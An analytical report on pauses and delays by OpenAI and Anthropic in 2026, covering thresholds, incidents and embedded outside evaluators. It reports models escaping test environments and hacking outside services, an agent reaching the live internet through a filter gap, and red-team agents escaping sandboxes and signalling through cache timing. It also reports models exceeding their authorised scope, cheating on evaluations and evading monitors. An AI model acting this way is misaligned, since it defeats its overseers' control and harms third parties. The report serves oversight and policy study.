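Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (June 2026), written mainly for the US federal government, proposes this kind of early investment. For biology, it recommends screening synthetic DNA orders, monitoring for unknown pathogens, stockpiling reusable respirators for essential workers, and making it harder for airborne disease to spread in buildings. Many of these measures would also help against natural outbreaks, so they are worth funding even if the AI threat arrives late or never arrives.

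For cybersecurity, the framework recommends funding national agencies to handle 10 to 100 times the current volume of reported flaws and process them in under seven days. It also recommends paying engineers to help small utilities, hospitals and school districts, and keeping a reserve of equipment that takes a long time to obtain, such as the protective relays that electricity grids need. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, similarly recommends support for automated defence and incident response. It also recommends keeping export controls on computing power, which could lengthen the adaptation period by slowing some developers that are catching up.

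Anthropic has a commercial interest in this agenda, since a better-prepared society would let it sell more capable models with fewer restrictions, and taxpayers would pay much of the cost of preparing. That is a reason to ask developers to contribute to the cost, but the defences would still be worth building. They would protect against models from any developer, including one that had made no safety commitments, whereas delaying a release restrains only the company that delays.

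The framework offers much less on loss of control, where Anthropic calls the resilience agenda less mature. It suggests ways to detect and shut down AI systems that act outside their developers' control. Delaying a release is also less useful against this danger, because a model can escape oversight while only the developer's staff are using it.

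## What happened when developers slowed down in 2026?

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped or delayed some of their work several times in 2026, usually for days or weeks, while competitors mostly carried on. Most of these pauses followed a security incident or a management decision. OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity was the only published threshold that clearly contributed to a delay.

| Case | Trigger | What stopped | Length | Condition for resuming | Was the condition public beforehand? |
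|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer pause | The July break-in at Hugging Face | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Hardened research systems and wider monitoring | No, OpenAI announced the pause afterwards |
| OpenAI, largest training run | The break-in and early evidence about Astra | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Stricter security and more evidence of alignment | Only in outline, from 18 August |
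| OpenAI, Astra | Signs that Astra was at the Critical level | Parts of Astra's training, testing and release | Until early September for the release | Safeguards suited to the Critical level | Yes, in general terms |
| OpenAI, September pause | An agent reached the live internet during training | Training, testing and tool use by the most capable models | 11 days | A confirmed repair and more attacks on its own defences | No, OpenAI published it during the pause |
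| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal safety tests | The public release planned for October | Open-ended | Unclear | Unclear |
| Anthropic, summer pause | Probably break-ins during misconfigured tests | Higher-risk training environments and outside cyber tests | Several weeks | Unclear | Unclear |
| Anthropic, next flagship model | No incident, according to Anthropic | The start of pretraining | At least six weeks | Anthropic's satisfaction with its own progress | No, Anthropic announced it during the delay |
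| Anthropic, internal use | Unclear | Full internal deployment of a frontier model | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Anthropic, general releases | Weak misuse filters | General release of some new frontier models | Open-ended | Better filters | Unclear |

### OpenAI's summer pause

In July, models that OpenAI was testing broke out of a controlled environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They also hacked four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a restricted way to run code, then decided case by case which other work could resume.

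OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes a longer stop. For two weeks, the company had paused reinforcement learning (RL) on its latest models intended for release. In RL, a model learns from rewards for good results. OpenAI's largest planned RL run was still on hold. Smaller runs and tests continued, partly so that OpenAI could study the models' behaviour before going ahead with the large run.

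OpenAI used the time to isolate risky work from the internet and extend its monitoring, which had not covered every run in which a model used tools. It began requiring monitoring for all RL training and evaluations involving tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. When the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

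OpenAI estimated that this monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covered. The company will still need that extra computing power after the pause, so the new safeguards may slow its research slightly for much longer than two weeks.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Ten days earlier, the company had said it wanted more evidence of alignment before restarting, but it had not said how much, so an outsider could not have predicted the restart or judged whether it came too soon. On 1 September, some smaller experimental runs were still on hold.

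### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI had a second reason to slow down. On 7 August, it determined that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public example of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

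OpenAI then required its strictest security for work on Astra. A significant number of training and testing jobs had to wait until the company could move them to better-protected systems. It also began monitoring all use of Astra with tools, including use outside training and evaluations. On 1 September, it confirmed that the model was at the Critical level and judged its safeguards good enough for release. It released Astra within days.

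This is the 2026 case that most resembles a working if-then commitment. OpenAI had published the threshold in advance, acted on preliminary evidence, and delayed both development and release while it added safeguards. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of jailbreak attempts to get forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also used the Hugging Face incident as the basis for tests in which a model could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. Sol tried to attack them in 56% of these tests, while Astra never did.

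But OpenAI designed these tests and decided what results were good enough. A refusal rate of 91.5% still lets through about one attempt in 12, which OpenAI's other filters must catch. OpenAI was also applying its Preparedness Framework, which contains the threshold, when Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting it.

The threshold's effect is also hard to separate from the break-in's. OpenAI paused RL for two weeks, including some of Astra's training, and attributed the pause to the break-in, in which Astra was not involved. OpenAI would probably have done much of the same security work without the Critical finding. The finding most clearly explains the extra monitoring and the delays to the Astra work that did not yet meet the strictest security standard.

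### Eleven days in September

The next pause followed an incident during a routine training task on 20 September. An OpenAI model was supposed to find information about a person from clues in a blog post, using only stored copies of web pages. When its search tool returned irrelevant results, it tried and failed to query other search engines with code. It then used a gap in the network filter to reach a public chatbot on the live internet.

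OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool-using inference (running an existing model) for its most capable models. According to the company's incident report, quoted in *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026), OpenAI would lift the pause only after confirming that it had closed the gap and doing more red-teaming (attacking its own defences to find weaknesses). The company also decided not to resume training the model involved, even though the training process had correctly penalised the behaviour.

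These terms were clearer than the ones in August, although OpenAI did not specify how much red-teaming would be enough. They also followed from a specific mistake in OpenAI's safety case (its argument that the training run was safe), which had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. Once that assumption proved false, the company had a good reason to stop, whatever the model scored on tests of dangerous capabilities.

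Some press coverage suggested a different cause. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) noted that OpenAI halted development hours after disclosing, on 25 September, that its agents had acted unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer. In one case, agents took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. These incidents may have added to the pressure on OpenAI, but its conditions for resuming concerned the network gap and the surrounding defences.

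OpenAI resumed RL training and internal inference on 1 October. The 11 days in the Tribune's headline, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, match a start on 20 September. The wider pause may have been a few days shorter, since OpenAI decided on it only after stopping the first run.

The red-teaming found much more than the original gap. Teams of AI agents escaped their restricted environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, they also found a way to communicate by manipulating data in a processor's cache (its short-term memory) and timing how long it took to load. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

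Training resumed, but frontier models now train without live internet access, using an "offline world" of stored web pages. OpenAI plans to keep this restriction until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget points out that the company did not describe what those improvements would look like. That condition is vague, unlike the fairly specific terms on which the pause ended.

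On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had also shelved a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date, partly because it was much better than Sol at staying within that scope. A developer evidently can't assume that a new version will be as well behaved as the last one.

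### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic's summer pause also followed security failures. In July, the company disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured tests. On 31 August, it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. An RL environment is a setting in which a model practises tasks, so a developer can pause the risky ones and continue training in the rest.

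Amodei announced on 30 November that pretraining for Anthropic's next flagship model would start in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. He said that no incident or credible concern about one had prompted the decision, and that Anthropic wanted to hold itself to a higher standard, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. He did not publicly define that standard.

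Anthropic says it used the time mainly to reassign staff and strengthen security. UA.News reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from capabilities work to teams for alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and that more than 100 other employees were in the process of moving. The company also began training sensitive models on isolated computing clusters, which makes their weights harder to steal, and was replacing some outside software with its own.

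Anthropic says it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. An "issue" could be anything from an outdated software package to a flaw that would let a thief copy a model. If Anthropic fixed all of them in November, it fixed about 600 a day, which suggests that most were minor or that it relied heavily on automation. The number is good evidence that the company did a lot of work, but it doesn't measure how much safer its systems became.

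The staff transfers may matter more than the six-week delay, because engineers who move to security for a year will affect Anthropic's pace for much longer. But Amodei acknowledged that the smaller research runs still under way would make up for part of the lost time.

Anthropic also postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones, The Straits Times reports. These steps are separate from its new 14-day wait before using a frontier model to improve later ones. According to Tech Trenches, the pause on releases depends on better misuse filters. There is no published test for these filters, so only Anthropic can tell when it has met that condition. The pause still allowed restricted releases, such as that of Claude Mythos 5.2.

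### How competitors responded

Competitors launched new models while OpenAI's training was paused. Reuters reported that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after OpenAI stopped its first run. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, the day before OpenAI resumed, though 9to5Google and Business Today reported that Google restricted access to the model at first.

These launches are weak evidence that anyone exploited the pause. Training, testing and preparing a frontier model takes much longer than ten days, so Anthropic and Google had almost certainly planned their releases before OpenAI stopped. If a rival had moved a launch forward or cut tests short, that would be evidence of exploitation, but neither has come to light. The launches do show that the two companies did not hold back their products in response to the pause.

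In August, the PYMNTS headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted the two companies. But in September, Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. Meta didn't present the delay as a response to OpenAI's, and Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down.

In June, Anthropic promised to slow down if the other leading developers verifiably did so. OpenAI's pause did not meet that condition, because it involved only one company and nobody outside could fully verify it. Anthropic could therefore launch Opus 5.5 without contradicting itself.

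OpenAI did not match Anthropic's delay in November either. Punto Informatico's *Anche OpenAI propone di limitare la superintelligenza* reports that OpenAI's post that day instead proposed limits on how far a superintelligence could exceed human intelligence. The site also reports that OpenAI announced more powerful models in the months after its own pause.

Competitors have been quicker to copy less disruptive measures. When Amodei promised on 12 September to give outside evaluators employee-like access, Sam Altman said the same day that OpenAI would match it (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). This fits Amodei's "Race to the Top" theory, in which a company adopts a responsible practice and rivals copy it to compete for staff and customers. But a company can host evaluators while it continues training, and the theory has less support for measures that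 would delay a rival by weeks.

Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a leading company also draws others into the race for capabilities, and that this harm may outweigh the benefits of the shared practices.

The US government did not press the others to follow. After OpenAI's September announcement, President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China and he intended to keep it there.

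### Incidents, thresholds and discretion

Developers' published policies dealt mainly with tests showing that a model was too capable, but OpenAI's clearest stops came when a model got out of its test environment or a network filter failed. Capability and containment are related, because a model that is better at hacking is also harder to contain. But a developer that watches only its capability thresholds could miss a serious failure in a model that is below all of them.

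Anthropic delayed pretraining in the same month that it told the SEC it had met its threshold for automated AI research. The two may be connected, since Amodei's main concern in the essay was recursive self-improvement. But Amodei called Anthropic's steps voluntary, and under the company's policy, meeting the threshold would have required a delay only if certain facts about its competitors were true. It is therefore safer to treat the delay as discretionary.

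OpenAI's conditions for resuming depended on its own repairs and tests, and Anthropic's on its own progress. Neither company gave a condition that depended on a competitor, a law or society's defences. OpenAI's policy lets it loosen safeguards when a rival's are weaker. But on 30 November, Altman and Brockman wrote for OpenAI that the company had paused in September without knowing what standards its rivals were applying, and that pausing had hurt its competitive position.

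This is evidence that some developers can slow down alone without falling too far behind, at least for short periods. OpenAI's two dated pauses totaled 25 days. If AI capabilities double every four months, a complete stop of that length would delay progress by about a fifth of a doubling, and Anthropic's six weeks would delay it by about a third. Both figures are upper limits, because each company continued some of its research. Neither company tried a pause that lasted until a new law passed or a rival reformed, which could cause a much longer delay.

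### What outsiders could confirm

Almost everything known about the length and scope of these pauses comes from the companies themselves. Outsiders can easily see that a public release is delayed once a company has announced a date, but they can see little evidence of a stop to training. OpenAI announced its summer pause after it had happened, and didn't announce its 1 October restart until 23 October.

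Outsiders have confirmed more about the incidents than about the pauses. An SEC spokesperson said the agents had not accessed any non-public information. Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, said agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack the Department of Education's website. OpenAI had not confirmed this, according to the Los Angeles Times. The department found no evidence of any impact on its website or databases.

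Some outside evidence also suggests that OpenAI's September testing found real problems. OpenAI's teams discovered a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, that could let attackers run their own code on affected systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's developers released updated versions and published a record of the flaw after OpenAI disclosed it. They had fixed the underlying error in their source code in February but had not released a new version, so OpenAI's discovery got the fix to users.

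The same article reports that METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents avoid monitoring for hundreds of their actions. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes. The findings are a reason for caution, though they don't show that OpenAI's defences were still poor in October. They also show that outside reviewers can find problems in a company's internal systems and need to return to check the fixes.

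Anthropic's claims have even less outside support so far. In October, the company agreed to an independent assessment of its models and safety practices by METR, which could eventually check some of those claims.

### Commercial explanations

Each company also had business reasons to slow down. OpenAI's agents had broken into other companies' systems, and the company has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. Any company in that position would want to limit its legal liability and reassure its customers. Lawmakers were also pressing AI developers to act, and a voluntary pause might have helped OpenAI avoid a compulsory one.

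The obvious commercial explanation for Anthropic's delay is its stock market listing. Anthropic went public on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, and Amodei announced the pretraining delay 11 days later. A reputation for caution may appeal to investors, customers and recruits. Amodei also used the essay to propose a law that would make rivals accept similar limits. Pretraining uses a lot of computing power, and a delay could free some of it to serve paying customers.

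Anthropic's shares rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on the day the essay appeared, after dipping below their $83 offer price the week before. Investors may have thought the delay would cost little, or they may have been reacting to something else. Announcing a late flagship product so soon after a listing still carried some commercial risk.

Amodei claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz accepts that it sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, but not always, and he adds that circumstances have sometimes forced its decisions in ways outsiders can't easily see. His assessment is also fair for the 2026 delays.

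The strongest sign that a company gave something up is OpenAI's decision not to resume training the model from the September incident. OpenAI could have fixed the network and continued, but it abandoned the model and lost the work already done, though nobody outside the company knows how much. For the other pauses, commercial and safety motives mostly favoured the same decision, so they are weak evidence of what either company would do if safety required a much longer pause that its business could not withstand.

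## Who decides that a condition has been met?

In 2026, the company that had made a safety promise usually decided whether the promise applied. Outside evaluators began to check some of those decisions, but companies kept much of the evidence from the public, and no evaluator could order a developer to stop. Better access to evidence won't solve the whole problem, because some conditions are hard to measure even with a company's private data.

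### Has a model crossed a threshold?

METR's time horizon is one of the best-known measures of what AI systems can do. It is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need.

The newest models are too capable for METR's time-horizon test, which METR considers unreliable above 16 hours with its current tasks. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd estimated from another index that Anthropic's Mythos model would have a horizon of about 40 hours, but the longest task in METR's set takes 30 hours. Beyond that point, a model can improve a great deal without a meaningful change in its score. A stricter measure, the length of task a model completes 80% of the time, helps for a while. Todd expected this to be about six hours for Mythos, which the test can still measure.

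Cheating also makes capabilities harder to measure. METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ranged from 11 hours to over 270, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated. If horizons double every four months, that gap equals about a year and a half of progress. Neither figure is obviously right. A model that cheats hasn't shown that it can do the task, but finding a hidden answer also takes skill, and that skill may be what matters for a cybersecurity threshold.

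An early warning level needs less precision, because acting too soon only means some extra preparation. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) cites Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, which passed the company's early warning level for cyberattacks. Google thought a revision within months might reach the threshold itself, so it sped up its work on safeguards. Newman and colleagues recommend wide safety margins. They also want governments, academics and civil society to help set the thresholds, as in the food and drug industries, where companies don't decide alone what is safe enough.

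Evaluators also need to test models early enough. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to work inside AI companies, but the timing of the break-in supports it. The most useful evidence comes from training and internal use, which only the company and the people it admits can observe.

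### Is a safeguard good enough?

Testing can prove that a safeguard fails, but not that it will always work. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. After its first analysis, CAISI thought the product's other protections would stop attackers from exploiting the flaws. It then combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the full attack worked about half the time.

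Even a perfect test result leaves some doubt. If a filter lets through 1% of attempts to get forbidden help, there is still about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) that testers will fail in all of 300 independent attempts. An attacker could then get past the same filter after a hundred or so tries. Attackers may also find methods that the testers never considered.

A developer can make its claim easier to check by stating in advance who the attacker is, how much effort the attacker will make, and what failure rate is acceptable. An evaluator can then judge whether the tests support that claim. Choosing the acceptable failure rate is a separate decision about risk, and technical skill gives an evaluator no special authority to make it.

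### Is a competitor ahead, or careless?

Some of Anthropic's promises to delay depend on clear evidence about its rivals. Outsiders mostly see public releases, which can be misleading. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. A rival that looked only at Claude's public versions would have missed all three.

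Suppose developer A releases a model two months before developer B releases an equally capable one. A held its model back for one month after finishing it, and B held its model back for four. A's real lead is 2 + 1 − 4 = −1 month, so B finished a month before A. A knows how long it held its own model back but usually has to guess the figure for B. A pause on releases makes release dates a less accurate measure of who is ahead, because a cautious developer that keeps finished models private will look further behind than it is.

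An evaluator with access to several companies could make a better estimate. Earlier in 2026, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies could approve which private evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control over its report. Pooling such evidence to compare competitors would be much more sensitive. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, the METR team now based at Anthropic cannot share its work even with METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. Anthropic also withholds the design of its models from evaluators, since they may work for other companies too. These precautions make Anthropic more willing to open its systems, but they prevent METR from simply combining its staff's knowledge to work out which company is ahead.

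Carelessness is even harder to judge from outside, because it depends on details such as whether monitoring covers every use of a model and how staff respond to an alarm. Outsiders can treat a published policy as evidence of what a company intends to do, and an incident as evidence that something went wrong. But a company with no known incidents may have been careful or lucky, or it may not have disclosed its failures.

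### Is AI doubling the pace of research?

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research depends partly on whether AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress. In a September 2026 system card (the safety report that accompanies a new model), the company found no sustained doubling attributable to AI. According to news coverage in November of an investigation by METR, Anthropic was improving its models nearly twice as fast as before.

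METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on an 11-week study of the company's internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models and figures on computing power, and about 15 interviews. The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. thezvi (Zvi Mowshowitz) quotes the finding that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, but it would not have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times.

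These findings are compatible because METR measured acceleration from all causes, while Anthropic's statement concerned only the part caused by AI and whether it had lasted. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty.

Suppose this means that AI accounts for 80% of the extra pace. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the extra pace is 0.9, and other causes account for 20% of that, or 0.18. Without AI, progress would be 1.18 times as fast as before, so AI multiplies the pace by 1.9 ÷ 1.18, or about 1.6. The table shows the same calculation for both ends of METR's interval.

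| Pace compared with before October 2025 | Estimated pace without AI | AI multiplies the pace by |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.10 | 1.4 |
| 1.9 | 1.18 | 1.6 |
| 2.8 | 1.36 | 2.1 |

On these assumptions, AI has doubled the pace only if the overall figure is at least 2.67, near the top of the interval. But the calculation may understate AI's effect, because progress might have slowed without AI as the easier improvements ran out. If the pace without AI had fallen to 0.9 of its earlier level, an overall figure of 1.9 would mean that AI had more than doubled the pace.

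Anthropic's current policy also requires a doubling of the fastest pace it had sustained without significant help from AI. METR's figure of 1.9 is just short of that too, if the period before October 2025 is a fair baseline. METR warned that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, so the acceleration would look smaller against a more typical period. It also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. But METR may be underestimating the acceleration if AI is taking over more research tasks and speeding up progress further.

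The estimates also rose as more data became available. thezvi reports that Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 in the card for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. A company can therefore publish a figure that is accurate for its released models but understates its current rate of progress.

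METR's sharper disagreement was with Anthropic's August Risk Report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the report's public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic reported a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

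METR's criticism is fair. Readers needed to know that Anthropic's private estimate was very close to a threshold with consequences for the company, and the public wording made the estimate look lower than it was. "Not yet" was still defensible as a best guess, because Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low.

Surveys of staff don't settle the question either. In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and speeding up employees doesn't speed up the whole company equally. Research also needs computing power, which AI coding help doesn't directly provide. A July note by METR (2026) includes a guess that researchers would have to become about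 3.5 times as productive for overall progress to double. If the same relationship held at higher levels, a twelvefold gain would speed up overall progress about fourfold, which is beyond the range METR found plausible.

METR (2026) had raised similar concerns in its May review of Anthropic's February Risk Report. It found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research. It criticised a staff survey for its small sample and framing, and said Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

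The choice of index also matters. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared four measures across the industry. Three showed faster progress around the time reasoning models appeared, but the fourth showed no acceleration, and Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate. A policy that requires a doubling therefore needs to specify the index, the baseline period and the models to include. A company that makes these choices after seeing the results may be able to decide whether the condition has been met.

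### The company, its board and government agencies

A developer's own staff have the best evidence about its models, but they also have the strongest reasons to conclude that no delay is needed. They may want to finish a project, and many own shares in the company.

A board can overrule a company's managers. At Anthropic, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve some of its Risk Reports. But directors rarely have the time or expertise to repeat a test, and the staff whose work they are judging decide much of what they see. The Trust can partly correct this by requesting an outside review and approving the reviewers, which gives managers less control over who checks their work.

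Government agencies can have both technical expertise and legal power. So far, though, CAISI and its British counterpart have tested OpenAI's models under voluntary agreements, more as invited experts than as regulators. When the US government used its power in June 2026 to order Anthropic to restrict two models, it did not publish its evidence. The public may have no way to check whether an agency's decision was right, even when the agency can make a company act on it.

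### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access to a developer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave such evaluators three tasks: checking that a company keeps its safety commitments, reporting incidents, and helping to assess models and how the company trains them. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks.

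CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees now work at Anthropic on these terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has narrower access and needs approval to publish. Anthropic is developing a middle tier that would let evaluators publish without approval but give them less access than METR has.

METR's November investigation was separate from this arrangement, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that explaining exactly what was driving the acceleration would show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat. That danger is real, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement. Under the new arrangement, Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow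 categories set in advance.

OpenAI's first arrangement was more restrictive. During a three-week pilot in the summer, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher, and OpenAI staff accompanied both on site. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public a broad summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

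On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, while Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish its findings. Apollo Research's terms are the most detailed of the four, and its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out its plan to investigate whether models try to undermine efforts to align or control them.

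| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people, continuing | Six people for four months |
| What they may see | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams see | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| What the company may withhold | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Information it considers infeasible or unsafe to share, or valuable intellectual property |
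| What they may publish | Findings on risks, incidents and practices, without a company veto | Two reports, including the questions Apollo could not assess |
| Redactions | Only in narrow categories, which METR may challenge publicly | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Power to stop training or release | None announced | None announced |

According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can also publish what it learns from OpenAI staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule prevents Apollo from publishing a careless remark as fact, but it could also keep an important warning private.

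thezvi welcomed the November agreements but concluded that they did not fulfil Sam Altman's promise to match Anthropic on employee-like access, and the terms support that conclusion. Apollo and Transluce get access chosen for particular tasks, and OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed. The agreements could still lead to valuable findings, especially as they cover unreleased models and training.

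### How independent are the evaluators?

AI companies choose their own evaluators and can decline to invite them back. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI often approves the members of an evaluation team and selects the staff they may interview. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) Control over interviews is especially damaging because evaluators may never meet the employees most worried about a problem.

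In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) objects to Amodei's comparison with banking because the law requires banks to have supervisors. He also expects pay to weaken the evaluators' independence. If they earn far less than the employees beside them, many will eventually want jobs at the company, and if its investors pay them similar salaries, they may be reluctant to criticise it.

METR avoids part of this problem by relying on donations and refusing payment for its assessments. But companies give it access and free use of their models, which it needs for its research. Anthropic says its evaluators must own no shares in the company and must not depend on it financially or operationally. The free access makes full operational independence hard to achieve.

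METR published its criticism of Anthropic's August report two weeks before the company's stock market listing, when a favourable review would have been especially valuable. This is good evidence that METR was independent in this case, although Anthropic had invited the investigation and controlled which details the public saw.

A shortage of people may be as serious as a lack of independence, because evaluators with complete freedom to publish would still miss problems if they had too little time to find them. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said it struggles to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. When three outside researchers investigated the Hugging Face break-in, they had six days on site and so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt,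 said the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

### Dates, measurements and judgement

A trigger can depend on a date, a measurement or someone's judgement. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones depends on a date. The Straits Times reports that Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anyone who can see a company's records of model use can check whether it waited, without needing a benchmark.

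It also limits how quickly AI systems can improve their successors, if each generation must wait before helping to build the next. The table shows the maximum number of generations a year.

| Time to build each generation | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 6.1 | 4.9 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| 14 days | 26.1 | 13.0 | 4.9 | 3.5 |

The 14-day wait slows development only modestly when a generation takes two months to build, but it halves the pace when building takes two weeks. It therefore works best for slowing very fast self-improvement. It fails if the danger remains when the wait ends, and it may also delay a harmless model. A company could weaken it by calling a new model a minor update, or by making fewer but larger improvements.

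A trigger based on measurement responds to the danger itself, but it fails when the test stops working or the result is close to the threshold. Suppose a company must slow down once the pace of progress has doubled, and METR's interval for the speedup is 1.5 to 2.8. Because the interval includes 2, the evidence doesn't settle whether the pace has doubled. The rule doesn't apply yet if someone must first show that the pace has doubled, but the company has to slow down immediately if it must show that the pace hasn't. The policy should specify who has to prove what, because that choice can matter more than another month of measurement when the evidence is this uncertain.

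Judgement can take account of things no benchmark covers, such as a suspicious pattern in a model's behaviour. Anthropic relies on judgement to decide when its training delay will end. But an outsider can't tell whether the company has applied a consistent standard or decided that it has waited long enough.

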